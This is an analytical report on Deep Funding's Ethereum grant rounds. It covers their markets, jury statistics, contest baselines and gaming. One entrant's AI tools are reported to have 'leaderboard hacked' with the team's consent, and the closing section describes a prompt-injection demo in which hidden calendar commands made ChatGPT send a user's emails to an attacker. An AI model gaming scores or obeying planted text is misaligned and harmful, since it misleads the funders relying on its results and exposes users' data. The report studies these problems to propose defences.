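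This selection rule suits someone deciding what to watch, because it hardly matters whether a film he will skip deserves a 20 or a 35. A grant programme also pays lower-ranked projects, so it needs accurate prices for them too. Kleros's account gives no results because it was published while trading was still open. Lesaege could make the experiment much more informative by watching the other 11 films, which would take about a day, and comparing his scores with their final prices.

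### What the trial run's traders earned

*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that traders staked more than $10,000 in the trial run's market. The organisers gave ten model builders money to trade with. Five made a profit, three made small losses, and the update doesn't mention the other two. The organisers did not recover about $6,000 of the $44,000 they supplied as liquidity.

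The operators describe this loss as the price of information, assuming that trading brought prices closer to the jury's weights. The loss is some evidence that it did. Fees aside, traders as a group can gain only what is lost on the liquidity, and they gain by buying tokens that turn out to be worth more than they paid. A gain of $6,000 is large on a little over $10,000 staked.

This doesn't show that the builders were good at predicting a jury. Many of the answers that settled the market were already public as the contest's training data, so a trader could calculate part of the result instead of forecasting it. Traders as a group also gained $6,000, so five winners out of ten is weak evidence of skill.

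The operators take the result as a sign that a community can earn or lose money according to its judgment. But for GG24, Seer, the platform that hosts the market, lets subsidised builders keep any profit and return only what is left if they lose. A builder with a $500 subsidy could stake it all on a bet with an even chance of doubling it or losing it. The bet breaks even on average, but the builder can expect to gain $250 because Seer covers the loss. These terms bring in people without savings but weaken the financial discipline that was supposed to distinguish the market from a contest.

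None of this trading affected the trial run's grants, which followed the winning contest model.

### Liquidity and timing

Traders in these markets mostly deal with an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of tokens and cash and raises a token's price as people buy it. The amount in the pool determines how far each trade moves the price. In the simplest version, spending $100 on a token multiplies its price by

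(1 + 100/*L*)²

where *L* is the cash in the pool. With $100 in the pool, the price quadruples. With $1,000 it rises by 21%, and with $10,000 by 2%.

The operators used a different version, which concentrates liquidity within a range of prices, but they report the same difficulty. Prices barely move from where they started if there is too much liquidity, and swing wildly if there is too little. The liquidity setting therefore affects a project's grant, even though it has nothing to do with the project's value.

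They suggest trying a liquidity-sensitive market maker, in which prices move easily at first and become steadier as trading grows. Nobody would have to guess the right depth in advance, although someone would still have to choose how quickly depth increases. The operators found no standard open-source version.

GG24 seems to have had too little trading. The operators had counted only $1,500 in trades by their update, compared with the $30,000 planned for liquidity. Prices probably hadn't moved far from their model-generated opening values. *Lessons from Building Verdict* treats such opening values as a safeguard, because good ones give reasonable results even when few people trade.

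But it also means the jury could have very little influence on the grants. In a contest, the jury's answers determine which model is used to divide the money, while in the market they settle bets and affect the grants only if traders anticipate them and move the prices. With hardly any traders, most of the money would be divided according to AI estimates, however carefully the jury answered. Gitcoin lets human judgment override the market when prices are very volatile or someone appears to have manipulated them.

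Gasquez objects that trading early can matter more than having a good model. Suppose a token opens at 2 cents and the jury will value it at 5. An early trader with a rough model buys until the price reaches 4.5 cents, paying about 3.25 cents on average and gaining 1.75 cents per token. A later trader with a perfect model can only buy between 4.5 and 5 cents, gaining 0.25 cents per token on average.

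Rewarding speed makes sense in markets where people need the right price as soon as possible. Deep Funding uses the prices only once, at the end, so it gains little from having them corrected in the first hour. The contest gives slower builders another way to earn money. The operators want builders to submit bots that could trade in any future round, and to let other people fund the successful ones. This would save builders from starting again each time, but it would probably make the race to trade first faster. Collecting orders over a period and filling them at one price would remove the advantage of trading first.

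### Where the GG24 round stands

Gitcoin reports that it distributed GG24's quadratic funding by 13 November 2025. When the Deep Funding operators moved the end of their round to the close of GG25, they postponed publishing the jury's evaluations, settling the markets and fixing each repository's share of the $350,000.

They have since published some of the evaluations for use in the contest, including dependency weights for three projects and originality scores for 16. By early October 2026, no one had publicly reported the full evaluations, a market settlement or a payment to projects. At the early prices in the operators' update, the leading project, a developer toolkit called Foundry, would receive $11,550, including the part it passes on to its dependencies.

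A builder in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* found that market prices "diverged hard from jury truth" for repositories whose originality scores were already public. In a busy market, traders would have closed those gaps almost immediately, since they knew roughly what the tokens should pay. The builder gives no figures, and the committee could still reject some of the answers before settlement. A trader who spotted the gap would also have had to lock up money for months, with no fixed settlement date, for a fairly small profit.

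## Judging whether the resulting weights are any good

The trial run and GG24 score a set of weights by how closely it fits the jury's judgments. In his notes on Deep Funding, Gasquez objects that the organisers have no other measure of success. Researchers can test image-recognition software by counting how many objects it identifies correctly, and he asks what the equivalent would be for a list of grants. He also wants falsifiable hypotheses, since without them nobody can show that Deep Funding is better than other methods.

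The operators' metrics don't fill this gap. In *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, they plan to count evaluations, evaluators, trading wallets, money wagered and valid contest entries, along with the share of jury answers that the committee accepts. Nearly all of these measure activity, and a round could do well on every one while still sending most of the money to the wrong projects.

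A funder also needs to decide in advance what would count as failure. In the comments on Gitcoin's retrospective on the GG23 forecasting challenge, someone asked how small the models' error would have to be before anyone ran a simulated round. Part of the reply was that "error is sometimes a feature and not a bug", because a project can be popular without being effective, and a model that gives it less may be right. That is plausible for some projects, but if a model gets credit both for matching the actual grants and for differing from them, no result can show that it failed.

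### Why not pay according to the jury directly?

If the organisers collect enough comparisons to link all the projects, those comparisons already imply a weight for each project. Gasquez asks why they don't simply use those weights to pay out the money.

The organisers want the market to remove noise from the jury's scores and to extend them to items that no juror has checked. Yeung and colleagues distinguish a project's true weight from the jury's estimate of it, and note that nobody can measure the true weight in practice. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg similarly argues that a market lets the organisers collect less data and that a crowd of traders may predict the jurors well.

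The need to price unchecked items is a good reason not to rely on the jury alone for dependencies. It matters less for the 98 seed projects, which a modest jury could cover, so there the case rests mostly on removing noise. Nobody can check that directly without knowing the true weights, but there is an indirect test:

1. Divide the jurors at random into two halves.
2. Compute weights directly from the first half's answers.
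3. See whether those weights or the market's prices better predict the second half's answers.

The market has added something if its prices score better. Otherwise, the funder could have paid according to the jury and saved the cost of the market. The same test works for a contest model, provided its builder hasn't seen the second half's answers.

The trial run gives only hints. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez writes that fitting weights directly to the published comparisons, with no other data, would have earned a top-three place on the leaderboard, but that this approach "doesn't generalize at all". An entrant who submitted such a fit reports a score of 0.004 on the final leaderboard. The score is probably in points rather than a measure of error, since another entrant reports getting no points. If so, the direct fit did poorly on the held-out comparisons. The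 organisers have the data to settle the question.

### The limit set by disagreement

Jurors contradict one another, so no set of weights can match all their answers. In the early data that kronosapiens analysed, two jurors chose the same winner in 63% of seed-project pairs and 89% of dependency pairs. Suppose that each juror independently picks the majority's favourite with the same probability *p* for every pair. Two jurors agree if both pick the favourite or neither does, so for seed projects

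*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.63

which gives a *p* of about 0.76. A perfect model, meaning one that always names the majority's favourite, would therefore match a single juror's answer only 76% of the time. For dependencies, the same calculation gives 94%.

These figures are the highest the ceiling could be at those rates of agreement, because some pairs are harder than others. At the opposite extreme, jurors might be unanimous on 26% of seed-project pairs and evenly split on the other 74%. They would still agree 63% of the time (26% plus half of 74%), but a perfect model would also match only 63% of their answers. The ceiling is therefore between 63% and 76% for seed projects, and between 89% and 94% for dependencies.

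The samples are also small, so the estimates of *p* are imprecise. For seed projects, the plausible range of agreement (51% to 74%) puts *p* between 57% and 85%. For dependencies, with 28 pairs, *p* could be between 84% and 98%. If a model matches 70% of jurors' answers on seed projects, a funder can't tell whether it is nearly perfect or has a lot of room to improve.

Asking several jurors about the same pair would measure agreement more precisely and give models a more reliable target. If *p* is 0.76, the majority of five jurors would pick the true favourite about 90% of the time. In the trial data that Gasquez examined, only 69 pairs had answers from more than one juror, and those jurors were unanimous on 58% of them.

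Gasquez found no juror who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. This may suggest that jurors hold consistent but different opinions, rather than answering carelessly. But this is weak evidence because a juror who compares a dozen random pairs from 45 projects will rarely complete such a loop.

### Is the sample large enough?

A funder needs many more jury answers to calculate weights from them than to choose between models that others have built.

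To calculate them, Gasquez points to Rank Centrality, which turns comparisons into scores using a random walk. An imaginary walker moves from project to project. At each step, the walker considers a project that jurors have compared with the current one, and is more likely to move there the more often jurors preferred it. A project's score is the share of time the walker spends there.

According to Gasquez, theory and experiments show that on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons are enough for accurate scores, where *n* is the number of projects. The comparisons must also form a well-connected graph. Otherwise, the walker can get stuck for a long time in a group of projects that has few comparisons with the rest.

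For 98 projects, *n* log *n* is 98 × 4.58, or about 450. Midway through GG24, the operators had less than half that many comparisons of seed projects, about 200. But "on the order of" leaves out a constant factor, so the number needed could be well above 450. For the trial run's 45 projects, *n* log *n* is only about 170, yet Gasquez had 407 comparisons when he found that leaving out one juror changed the scores by a third on average. The trial run is an imperfect guide, because extreme multipliers caused much of that instability and Rank Centrality normally uses only which project won each comparison. Still, 450 is better treated as a bare minimum than as a guarantee.

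In Verdict, the top-three picks of twenty jurors would imply another 5,700 comparisons. But these all come from 60 choices, and they don't show how the projects outside a juror's top three compare with one another.

Each of the 83 parents needs its own set of dependency weights. With an average of 44 dependencies per parent, the same rule would require about 14,000 comparisons. The operators had 240 judgments, so they have to rely on models or markets for most of these weights.

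Choosing between models is more realistic. Gitcoin claims that a careful jury check of a small sample can validate all the weights an AI proposes. This is true of a model's average performance, for the same reason that a poll of a thousand people works about as well in a large country as in a small one. With 221 randomly chosen comparisons, the number held out in the trial run, a funder can estimate to within about 6 percentage points how often a model agrees with jurors, whether the graph has a thousand links or 40,000.

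An average can still hide bad errors. If a model gave absurd weights to 1% of the projects, only about four of the 221 comparisons would include one of them. The sample is also too small to reliably tell two good models apart. Suppose two models pick different winners in a fifth of the pairs, and jurors agree with the better model in 55% of those. Over 221 comparisons, the better model would tie or lose about 30% of the time.

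### How the contest entries compare with simple baselines

A contest score means little without the score of a simple baseline, such as giving every project the same amount. The operators' update on the trial run, which had 30 entries, gives neither the winner's score nor a baseline score.

According to the entrants' write-ups, the best possible fit to 374 of the published comparisons had an average penalty of 4.22. An entrant who later took part in GG24 reports a score of 6.46 on the private comparisons from the previous round, presumably the trial run. We can't tell whether 6.46 beats an equal split without knowing the equal split's penalty on the same comparisons. Anyone with the private data could calculate it easily, because an equal split always predicts a ratio of 1, so its penalty is the average squared logarithm of the jurors' multipliers.

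#### GG24

No official final scores for GG24 have turned up, so the figures below come from entrants' own accounts in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. The dependency contest is the easiest to assess because the organisers published the jury's weights for three repositories. Many of the best leaderboard scores came from entrants who used those published weights, so these scores are little evidence of how well the models did on the other 80 repositories. Tests that hide one of the three repositories from the model are more informative.

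| Weights | Average error per repository | Share of the money misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | At least 1.4 | At least 70% |
| Model with 45 features, tested on a repository it hadn't learned from | 0.63 | 32% |
| Model with 22 features, tested the same way | 0.38 | 19% |
| AI starting weights from the jury app, unchanged | 0.35 | 17% |
| Blend of eight signals, fitted to the answers used to score it | 0.30 | 15% |

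The error is the sum of the absolute differences from the jury's weights, averaged over the three repositories. Entrants reported it in different forms; the builder of the 45-feature model, for example, gave an average per dependency, which has to be multiplied by the number of dependencies to get the sum. The equal-split figure is a lower bound calculated from the largest of the jury's weights.

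All the models did far better than an equal split. But neither of the two tested on a hidden repository beat the AI weights that every entrant could download and submit unchanged. The 22-feature model came from more than two months' work on the contest and over 500 calls to a language model. Only the blend beat the AI weights, and its builder had tuned it on the answers used to score it.

Three repositories are too few for a firm conclusion, and the comparison is biased toward the starting weights, because maintainers saw those weights in their tables and corrected only some of them. Still, a funder could reasonably ask what the contest added.

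For the seed projects, one entrant in the same thread started with nearly equal weights and found the score improved each time they made the weights more unequal. The best reported score was 1.193, with about 37% of the weight on Solidity. If the scoring rule was the sum of absolute errors, that list still misplaced about 60% of the money. Another entrant's model scored 0.477 in the entrant's own tests, but the two scores may be based on different jury data.

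The second entrant also tested PageRank, a standard measure of how central an item is in a network, on the dependency graph. The entrant reports a correlation of −0.13 with the jury's weights and describes the two as anti-correlated. With at most 98 repositories, a correlation that small could easily arise by chance, so it is safer to conclude that PageRank didn't help. The entrant's explanation that jurors rate Ethereum's client programs and specifications highly, even though other code rarely depends on them, still makes sense.

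In the originality contest, one builder reported an average error of 0.189 on a first attempt, and another reached 0.152 after 22 versions. A simple baseline would be to give every project the jury's average score. If the jury's scores were about as spread out as the first builder's predictions, with a standard deviation of 0.166, this baseline would have an error of around 0.13, lower than both entries. The jury's scores may well vary more than that, which would raise the baseline's error, and neither builder reports it.

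#### The GG23 challenge

The GG23 challenge has the clearest baseline. Entrants had 36 hours between the close of applications and the start of donations to predict how $1.5 million would be divided. Gitcoin received 11 valid entries.

| Entry | Error |
|---|---|
| David Gasquez | 0.016 |
| Omniacs | 0.0173 |
| Limonada | 0.018 |
| Lowest-ranked entry | 0.034 |
| Model without useful features | About 0.04 |

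If the errors are shares of the $1.5 million, the winner's typical miss was about $24,000 per project, compared with $60,000 for the baseline. Even the lowest-ranked entry did better than guesswork. However, the baseline error of 0.04 is an estimate from the technology chief of Pond, which hosted the contest, and the comparison is valid only if the baseline and the entries were scored on the same test data. Omniacs.DAO reported in *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge* that it was in first place with a score of 0.0425, so the provisional leaderboard probably used different data from the final one.

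Guessing is also an easy baseline to beat in a recurring grant programme. Gitcoin lists the number of contributors and the amount each gave in past rounds among the most useful predictors. A fairer baseline would be to predict that every returning project gets the same share as last time, but Gitcoin doesn't report how well that would have done.

More importantly, the challenge did not involve a jury. The models predicted how much funding projects would receive under Gitcoin's existing methods, which Deep Funding's organisers criticise for rewarding popularity. The result is good evidence that models can forecast a grant round, but not that they can identify the projects experts would value most.

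### Tests a funder should ask for

A fresh jury of people who had no part in the round would answer a new random set of pairs, without seeing AI suggestions. The organisers would then check how often the final weights, the first jury's own weights and a simple baseline each agree with those answers. About 200 comparisons would measure each rate of agreement to within roughly 6 percentage points. GG24's jurors have been slow to finish, so the organisers could start by reserving for this test everyone who answers after trading and submissions close.

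Every results table should include a baseline. Useful ones include an equal split, the previous round's weights, the unchanged AI starting weights and a direct fit to the jury's answers, all of which require very little computation.

One GG24 entrant had 627 jury comparisons to learn from, but they covered only 43 of the 98 seed projects. The entrant estimated weights for the other 55 largely from similar projects. A single average would hide large errors on those 55, so the organisers should report a separate score for pairs in which neither project appeared in the training data. For dependencies, they could pick a dozen of the 80 remaining repositories at random and have maintainers fill in a blank table, so that the AI's starting weights can't influence the answers.

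Gasquez suggests reporting which mechanism comes closest to each juror's judgments. This would show whether the final weights are acceptable to most of the jury or a compromise that suits nobody.

**A blind comparison with another grant method.** Gitcoin's tooling and infrastructure programme put $200,000 through quadratic funding and $350,000 through Deep Funding, and projects in the quadratic funding round could also apply to Deep Funding. For projects that took part in both, the organisers could show independent experts the two splits without labels and ask which is fairer. This would give Gasquez his falsifiable hypothesis. If 30 experts took part, at least 21 would need to choose Deep Funding's split for the result to be convincing.

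None of these tests measures whether the grants do any good, which a funder may also care about. One team in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* asked whether the grants are supposed to reward past work or help Ethereum most in the future. An ageing project with plenty of competitors might deserve a large share for its past work but very little if the aim is future benefit. The jury is asked about value already delivered, so even a perfect fit to its answers wouldn't show that the money helps.

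The organisers could judge the weights by following the projects after paying them. They already want to track how many of the roughly 3,000 repositories claim their money. They could also compare maintenance work at projects that narrowly made the winning model's top 80 with work at those that narrowly missed it.

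## How model builders optimise toward what the jury samples

Goodhart pressure is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people earn rewards for scoring well on it. Deep Funding's organisers want to pay projects according to their value, but they can only pay model builders for matching the jury answers that a committee has accepted. These goals conflict whenever jurors are mistaken, follow a suggestion in the app, or give a good answer that the committee rejects. For example, if jurors overrate famous projects, a builder who notices earns more by overrating them too than by correcting the mistake.

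### Four kinds of Goodhart pressure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure and a goal come apart. Deep Funding has examples of each:

- *Regressional*: choosing the highest score partly means choosing good luck. In the trial run, a limited set of noisy answers ranked 30 entries, so the winner's weights would probably fit a new set of answers less well.
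- *Extremal*: a pattern that holds over the usual range breaks down at the extremes. One GG24 entrant compared 33 of their own submissions and found that more unequal weights almost always scored better. But a list that set three-quarters of the weights to zero did worse than many less extreme ones.
- *Causal*: the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does nothing for the goal. Weights close to the AI estimates in the jury app tend to match maintainers' answers, partly because the maintainers started from those estimates. Moving a model closer to them can improve its score without making it better informed.
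- *Adversarial*: people with other aims manipulate the measure. According to the same entrant, a few rivals used several accounts to get extra attempts at the leaderboard.

A builder's job is to predict the jury, so learning from past answers is fair. One test for exploitation is whether a tactic would still help if new jurors answered new questions without AI suggestions. If it wouldn't, the builder is exploiting the particular sample or the app, even if the rules allow it.

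### Fitting the jury's answers

An entrant called Limonada, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, aimed directly at the quantity the organisers would compute, fitting weights to the published comparisons using Huber loss as the contest rules describe. For projects missing from those comparisons, the entrant estimated weights from their characteristics and their role in Ethereum. Limonada then simulated jurors with random noise in their opinions and refitted the weights repeatedly to find rankings that stayed stable.

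The write-up doesn't report a score. The method is statistically reasonable, because an opinion that most jurors share should reappear in a new sample, but it also carries over any mistake that most jurors share.

Another entrant, David, wanted to score projects that no juror had compared. He turned a short description of each project into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. He then used the public comparisons to learn which kinds of project jurors favoured, and combined the result with weights that several AI agents had agreed on. Finally, he gave an agent the public leaderboard's comparisons and asked it to review the projects one by one, making small changes where the data clearly justified them.

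David reports no score either. His embedding method could work on new questions, but the final edits are harder to defend because the agent saw the same answers that the leaderboard used for scoring. A better leaderboard score could therefore come from copying individual answers. David could have checked for this by hiding some of the comparisons from the agent.

Umer Farooq's entry tries to prevent this kind of overfitting. It combines a fitted model with a fixed reference list:

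log weight = *α* × (log weight in the reference list) + (1 − *α*) × (the model's prediction)

A higher *α* limits how much the entry can fit noise in the answers. But it also pulls the entry towards the reference list, which came with the contest and which every other entrant could see.

### Hand-scored lists

Some entrants relied mostly on their own judgment. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, collinsaondongu gave every project a score by hand, with 95 to 100 for the main programming languages and as little as 28 for some infrastructure. A project's weight was then proportional to

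exp(score / *T*)

where *T*, the "temperature", controls how unequal the weights are. This is the list that ended up with about 37% of the weight on Solidity, because the entrant kept lowering *T*, from 35 to 4, as the leaderboard score improved.

The projects' ranking never changed, so the entrant learned from the leaderboard only how unequal the weights should be. A project 20 points below another gets a little over half as much money at a temperature of 35, but only 1/148 as much at 4. At that temperature, Solidity would receive about $130,000 of the $350,000 pool, and a project 40 points lower would receive about $6. The entrant planned to try even lower temperatures. Errors on small projects barely affect the contest score, so an entrant can wrongly cut their funding to almost nothing and see little change in the score.

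Another entry in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* multiplied the logarithm of a project's GitHub stars by hand-set factors for its category and importance. The builder compared the first version with what they call the trial jury's rankings, then corrected the largest differences. For example, mev-boost, which most Ethereum validators use to obtain blocks, rose from 49th place to 9th. The average error in rank fell from 11.1 places to 7.2.

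Learning from an earlier jury is fair, but the entry presents this improvement as validation even though the builder had used the same rankings to make the corrections. The entry also says that the jury placed the programming language Fe 72nd out of 98, but the trial run covered 45 repositories, so at least some of those ranks probably came from a model rather than the jury.

In the originality contest, Oleh RCL sorted the 98 projects into 16 categories, gave each category a score, and added small adjustments for programming language. The average error on the 16 public jury answers was 0.0203, compared with about 0.12 for always guessing the jury's average.

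Oleh says the scores come from knowledge of the field and were not fitted to the answers, but Oleh also compared several versions on those 16 answers and kept the best. The 16 projects fall into 11 categories, so there is roughly one hand-set number for every one and a half answers. The scores may still be good, but a close match on these answers can't show that. Another entrant, Umair, tested a simpler model by leaving out one answer at a time and reported an error of 0.061. This is three times as high as Oleh's error, but it is a more believable estimate of how well a model would do on a new project.

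### The loop through the pre-filled weights

In the dependency contest, the jury app pre-filled the weights with AI estimates, which gave builders a shortcut. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, an entrant called Anas guessed that most jurors would edit only a few of these weights, and so made them the strongest part of the model. Anas blended them with other public signals, the most useful being whether the same developers had worked on both the project and its dependency. On the answers used to tune it, this eight-signal blend scored 0.30, beating the unchanged AI weights at 0.35 (lower is better).

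The builder of the 45-feature model trained it to predict only how the jury's weights would differ from the pre-filled ones. Its features included code analysis and GitHub statistics, but the three taken directly from the pre-filled weights accounted for 77% of the model's measured gain in accuracy.

These entries complete a loop in which an AI writes the default weights, jurors leave many of them in place, and models that copy the defaults score well. Suppose the AI gives a library 10% of the credit. The maintainer would have written 5% on a blank form, but leaves the 10% because it doesn't look wrong enough to change. A model that copies the 10% has no error, while one that correctly predicts the maintainer's own opinion is off by 5 percentage points. The unchanged answer also makes the AI's default look correct.

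The released answers give some idea of how far this goes. For prysm, one of Ethereum's client programs, the four largest weights are 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. For Hardhat, the six largest are 0.32, 0.11, 0.11, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.06. These round numbers suggest that a person chose them. Together they make up 70% of the credit for prysm's dependencies and 73% for Hardhat's. Some smaller weights on prysm's list, such as 0.0363, are unrounded and look more like AI estimates that the app rescaled to keep the total at 1.

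If so, human judgment determined most of the money for these two projects, and the loop mainly affects their many smaller dependencies. The third repository, checkpointz, is less reassuring because even its largest weights are unrounded. The maintainer may have agreed with the AI, left its numbers unchanged, or adjusted them some other way.

The organisers could measure how much the pre-filled weights influence maintainers by randomly doubling a few of the smaller ones before a maintainer opens the table. If the final weights for those libraries were also about twice as high as for comparable ones, maintainers would mostly be accepting the pre-filled values. The organisers would then have to correct the altered weights before paying anyone.

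The feedback loop could also get stronger from one round to the next. If the organisers use a winning model to suggest the next round's defaults, a model that won by copying the old defaults would influence the new ones.

### Tuning against the leaderboard

The dependency contest let entrants submit three lists a day and see a score for each. The score was the average error across the three repositories, and zero was perfect. Entrants' accounts allow a comparison on the same scale:

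| Weights | Public score | How the builder got there |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1.54 | No information about the dependencies |
| Ash's 22-feature model | 0.360 | Code analysis and language-model ratings, fitted to the released answers |
| AI starting weights | 0.346 | Downloaded from the contest's data |
| Omniacs' list | 0.343 | Small changes to the starting weights, guided by the leaderboard |
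| Ash's earlier list | 0.27 | More than 50 submissions of trial and error |
| Best list in one entrant's log of 44 submissions | 0.188 | Repeated adjustments, guided by the leaderboard |
| Ash's final list | 0.075 | Language-model prompts containing nearly correct weights |
| Several entrants' final lists | 0 | Released answers pasted in |

Omniacs gave much of the work to ChatGPT and Grok. The team writes that the AI "wanted to leaderboard hack a bit, and we didn't stop it". The AI changed a few weights at a time, checked the score, and continued in whichever direction improved it. In this contest the search improved on the starting weights by less than 1%. The team says it also let AI work freely in two other contests, and reports ranking first in the one for seed projects and third in the one for originality at the time of writing.

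The entrant who logged 44 submissions had more success with the same general approach. This entrant used three AI coding agents as well as their own scripts, but 19 submissions over six days improved the score by only about 0.013. The entrant later concluded that they had been tuning one kind of list instead of trying different ones.

An entrant who knows nothing about the projects can work out a leaderboard's hidden answers from its scores. The public score for originality was the average error on 16 projects. An entrant called bobsloki submitted a zero for everything and got 0.7688, which is the jury's average score for those projects. To find one project's answer, an entrant could change its zero to a 1. If the jury gave that project 0.9, its error would fall from 0.9 to 0.1, and the leaderboard score would fall by 0.8/16, or 0.05. If the project wasn't one of the 16, the score wouldn't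 change. Testing all 98 projects this way would take 99 submissions, or 33 days at three a day.

Bobsloki and an entrant called duemelin used less exhaustive versions of this idea. Bobsloki's model based on language-model opinions scored 0.180, worse than the 0.12 from guessing the jury's average for every project. A list that followed the direction in which earlier leaderboard scores had improved reached 0.031. Duemelin estimated the jury's answers from the known scores of 25 earlier submissions. The estimate barely correlated with either of the two sets of originality scores duemelin had started from. Twenty-five scores can't determine 98 values, so the estimate is weak evidence about projects outside the public sample.

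Computer scientists had studied this problem long before Deep Funding. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which an entrant submits random guesses, keeps those that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them. If entries are scored on 200 yes-or-no questions and the entrant makes 100 random submissions, the vote would get about 65% of those questions right but do no better than chance on new ones.

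One solution is to show a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise to repeat the old score. In GG24, entrants could see scores to so many decimal places that one of them detected rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. A minimum margin would have meant that entrants learned much less from submitting small changes to test the scoring, though no leaderboard can keep them from eventually working out a set of only 16 answers.

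Leaderboards based on human preferences still have this weakness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of their models on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers, and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Even if 27 versions are equally good, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. Entrants who submit dozens of lists to Deep Funding's leaderboard benefit from the same kind of luck.

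### After the organisers released the answers

According to the entrant with 44 submissions, the organisers released the jury's weights for the three public repositories before the deadline to help people who hadn't probed the leaderboard. Another entrant, James, who had held first place for several days with a score of 0.164, objected that anyone could now get a perfect score.

Ash used the answers to work out where the 22-feature model had gone wrong, then wrote new prompts for a language model. In the prompt for prysm, Ash wrote that three named dependencies should each get about 0.20 and another about 0.0002. Ash tried several language models and preferred Claude Sonnet 4.6, which returned exactly 0.20 for each of the three.

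The write-up says that the language model produced these weights independently, but the prompt had already supplied them. The improvement from 0.360 to 0.075 is therefore not evidence that the method can judge an unfamiliar repository. Ash is most confident in the older model and used it for most of the weight on the other 80 repositories. This is sensible, even though the older model scored worse in public than the list Ash built by trial and error.

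An entrant called bobs pasted in the released answers and used three different models for everything else. His own tests show that a perfect public score can mean little. His best-fitting model had an average error of 0.12 on the three repositories when trained on all of them. When he hid each repository in turn, the average error rose to 1.34, not much better than an equal split and far worse than the AI starting weights.

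### Defences against these tactics

| Defence | Trial run | GG24 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out answers | Yes | Yes, but the organisers released the dependency leaderboard's answers before the deadline |
| Fresh questions after the deadline | No report of any | No report of any, though jury answers were still arriving during the contests |
| Hidden jurors | No, Deep Funding named several | Proposed for the prediction market |
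| Limit on submissions | No figure reported | Three a day in the dependency contest |
| Judgments without AI suggestions | Yes | No |
| Review of write-ups | Yes | Yes |

Pasting and probing are useless for the final ranking if the held-out answers cover different projects or pairs from the public answers. Holding answers out doesn't remove the feedback loop through the pre-filled weights, because those answers come from the same app.

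Asking the jury new questions after the deadline would be safer still, because nobody could leak or probe answers that didn't exist yet. The fresh jury and blank dependency tables suggested earlier for testing the final weights would also work here, and would show whether models that copy the defaults deserve their scores.

Hiding jurors' identities would stop builders from modelling one person's habits. Builders could still model the preferences that most jurors share, but predicting those is their task in the contest.

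The submission limit was too generous. It allowed more than 230 attempts from a single account over the dependency contest's 11 weeks. Ten in total would be enough to catch formatting mistakes and compare a few serious models. The organisers would also need to check for duplicate accounts, and they could round the scores or use Blum and Hardt's rule.

Write-up review is helped by builders' openness about nearly all of these tactics. But reviewers mostly have to take a builder's word for how a model works, and Ash's and Oleh's accounts show that builders can think their methods are more independent than the evidence supports. Reviewers could ask finalists for code that runs from the beginning, then run it with and without the released answers to see how much of the score depended on them. They would still have to look for any answers the builder had written into a prompt or a hand-set number.

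## How funded projects can game the round, and the defences

Model builders in GG24 compete for about $20,000 in prizes, while the projects compete for $350,000. Unlike builders, maintainers can also change the repositories that models and jurors evaluate. No public report of a project manipulating a Deep Funding round has turned up, but this isn't much reassurance because GG24 hasn't paid out yet and few people have traded in its market.

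| Tactic | Observed or feared |
|---|---|
| Padding a repository with useless code or activity | Feared; a trial-run builder raised it |
| Splitting a project into several repositories | Feared; Grow the Pie, the one known case of a divided project, lost out |
| Planting instructions for an AI | Demonstrated against ChatGPT, not reported in Deep Funding |
| Buying one's own market tokens | Feared; the operators' example is hypothetical |
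| Trading just before the close | Reported in Bitcoin contracts on another market, only feared here |
| Sitting on the jury | Maintainers have judged their own dependencies; no report of biased answers |

### Padding and splitting repositories

A maintainer can make a repository look important by adding a lot of impressive code that nobody needs, or by making many trivial changes. One builder in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* listed artificial commits (recorded code changes) and inflated usage as ways to game their own model.

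Projects could easily have met GG24's admission rules with small edits. Correcting a typo would have counted as a recent code change, and a team that had described its repository as an app could have rewritten the description.

Padding seems less useful against the dependency models in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. In the 45-feature model, the length of a library's README (its introductory page) accounted for only about 1% of the measured gain in accuracy. Anas found that counts of stars and forks (other developers' copies) made predictions worse, so buying fake stars would achieve little. Shared developers, the most useful extra signal Anas found, may be easier to fake. If small contributions count, a library's maintainer could become a shared developer by getting a minor fix accepted into the larger project.

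Splitting a project pays when the weights differ less than the projects' real values do. For example, a project might be worth nine times as much as a typical one but get only three times the weight, the square root of nine. If its team splits it into three equal parts, each worth three typical projects, each part gets about 1.7 times the typical weight. Together the parts get 5.2 times the typical weight, 73% more than the original project. If weights matched values exactly, splitting would change nothing, and if they exaggerated the differences, the team would lose money by splitting.

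GG24's early prices were flat enough to make this a concern, but each part would first have needed to earn a place on the list. The operators suggest letting related repositories enter as a cluster, which would remove the penalty and the incentive to split projects.

### Text planted for an AI to read

In September 2025, the security researcher Eito Miyamura showed that hidden commands in a calendar invitation could make ChatGPT send a user's private emails to an attacker. Buterin responded on X that if an AI allocates funding, "people WILL put a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever they can. A jailbreak is text that gets an AI to ignore its restrictions. Richardson (2025), in *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against ‘Naive AI Governance,’ Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative*, and CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”* both quote Buterin's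 sentence.

Buterin instead proposed an open market of models like Deep Funding's, with spot checks that anyone can trigger and a human jury evaluates. He called this "inherently more robust" because many models are in use at once, so one trick is less likely to work on them all, and because both builders and outside speculators can profit from spotting and correcting problems.

GG24 has less of this protection than the argument implies. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, the AI that compared dependencies read a description of each one, taken from a software database or the library's own README. A planted instruction that manipulated this one system would have affected the market's opening prices, the maintainers' tables and the contest's baseline. The AI summaries that jurors read when comparing seed projects also drew on READMEs, but Niemerg tied those summaries to an existing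 ranking, which limits how much a README could change them.

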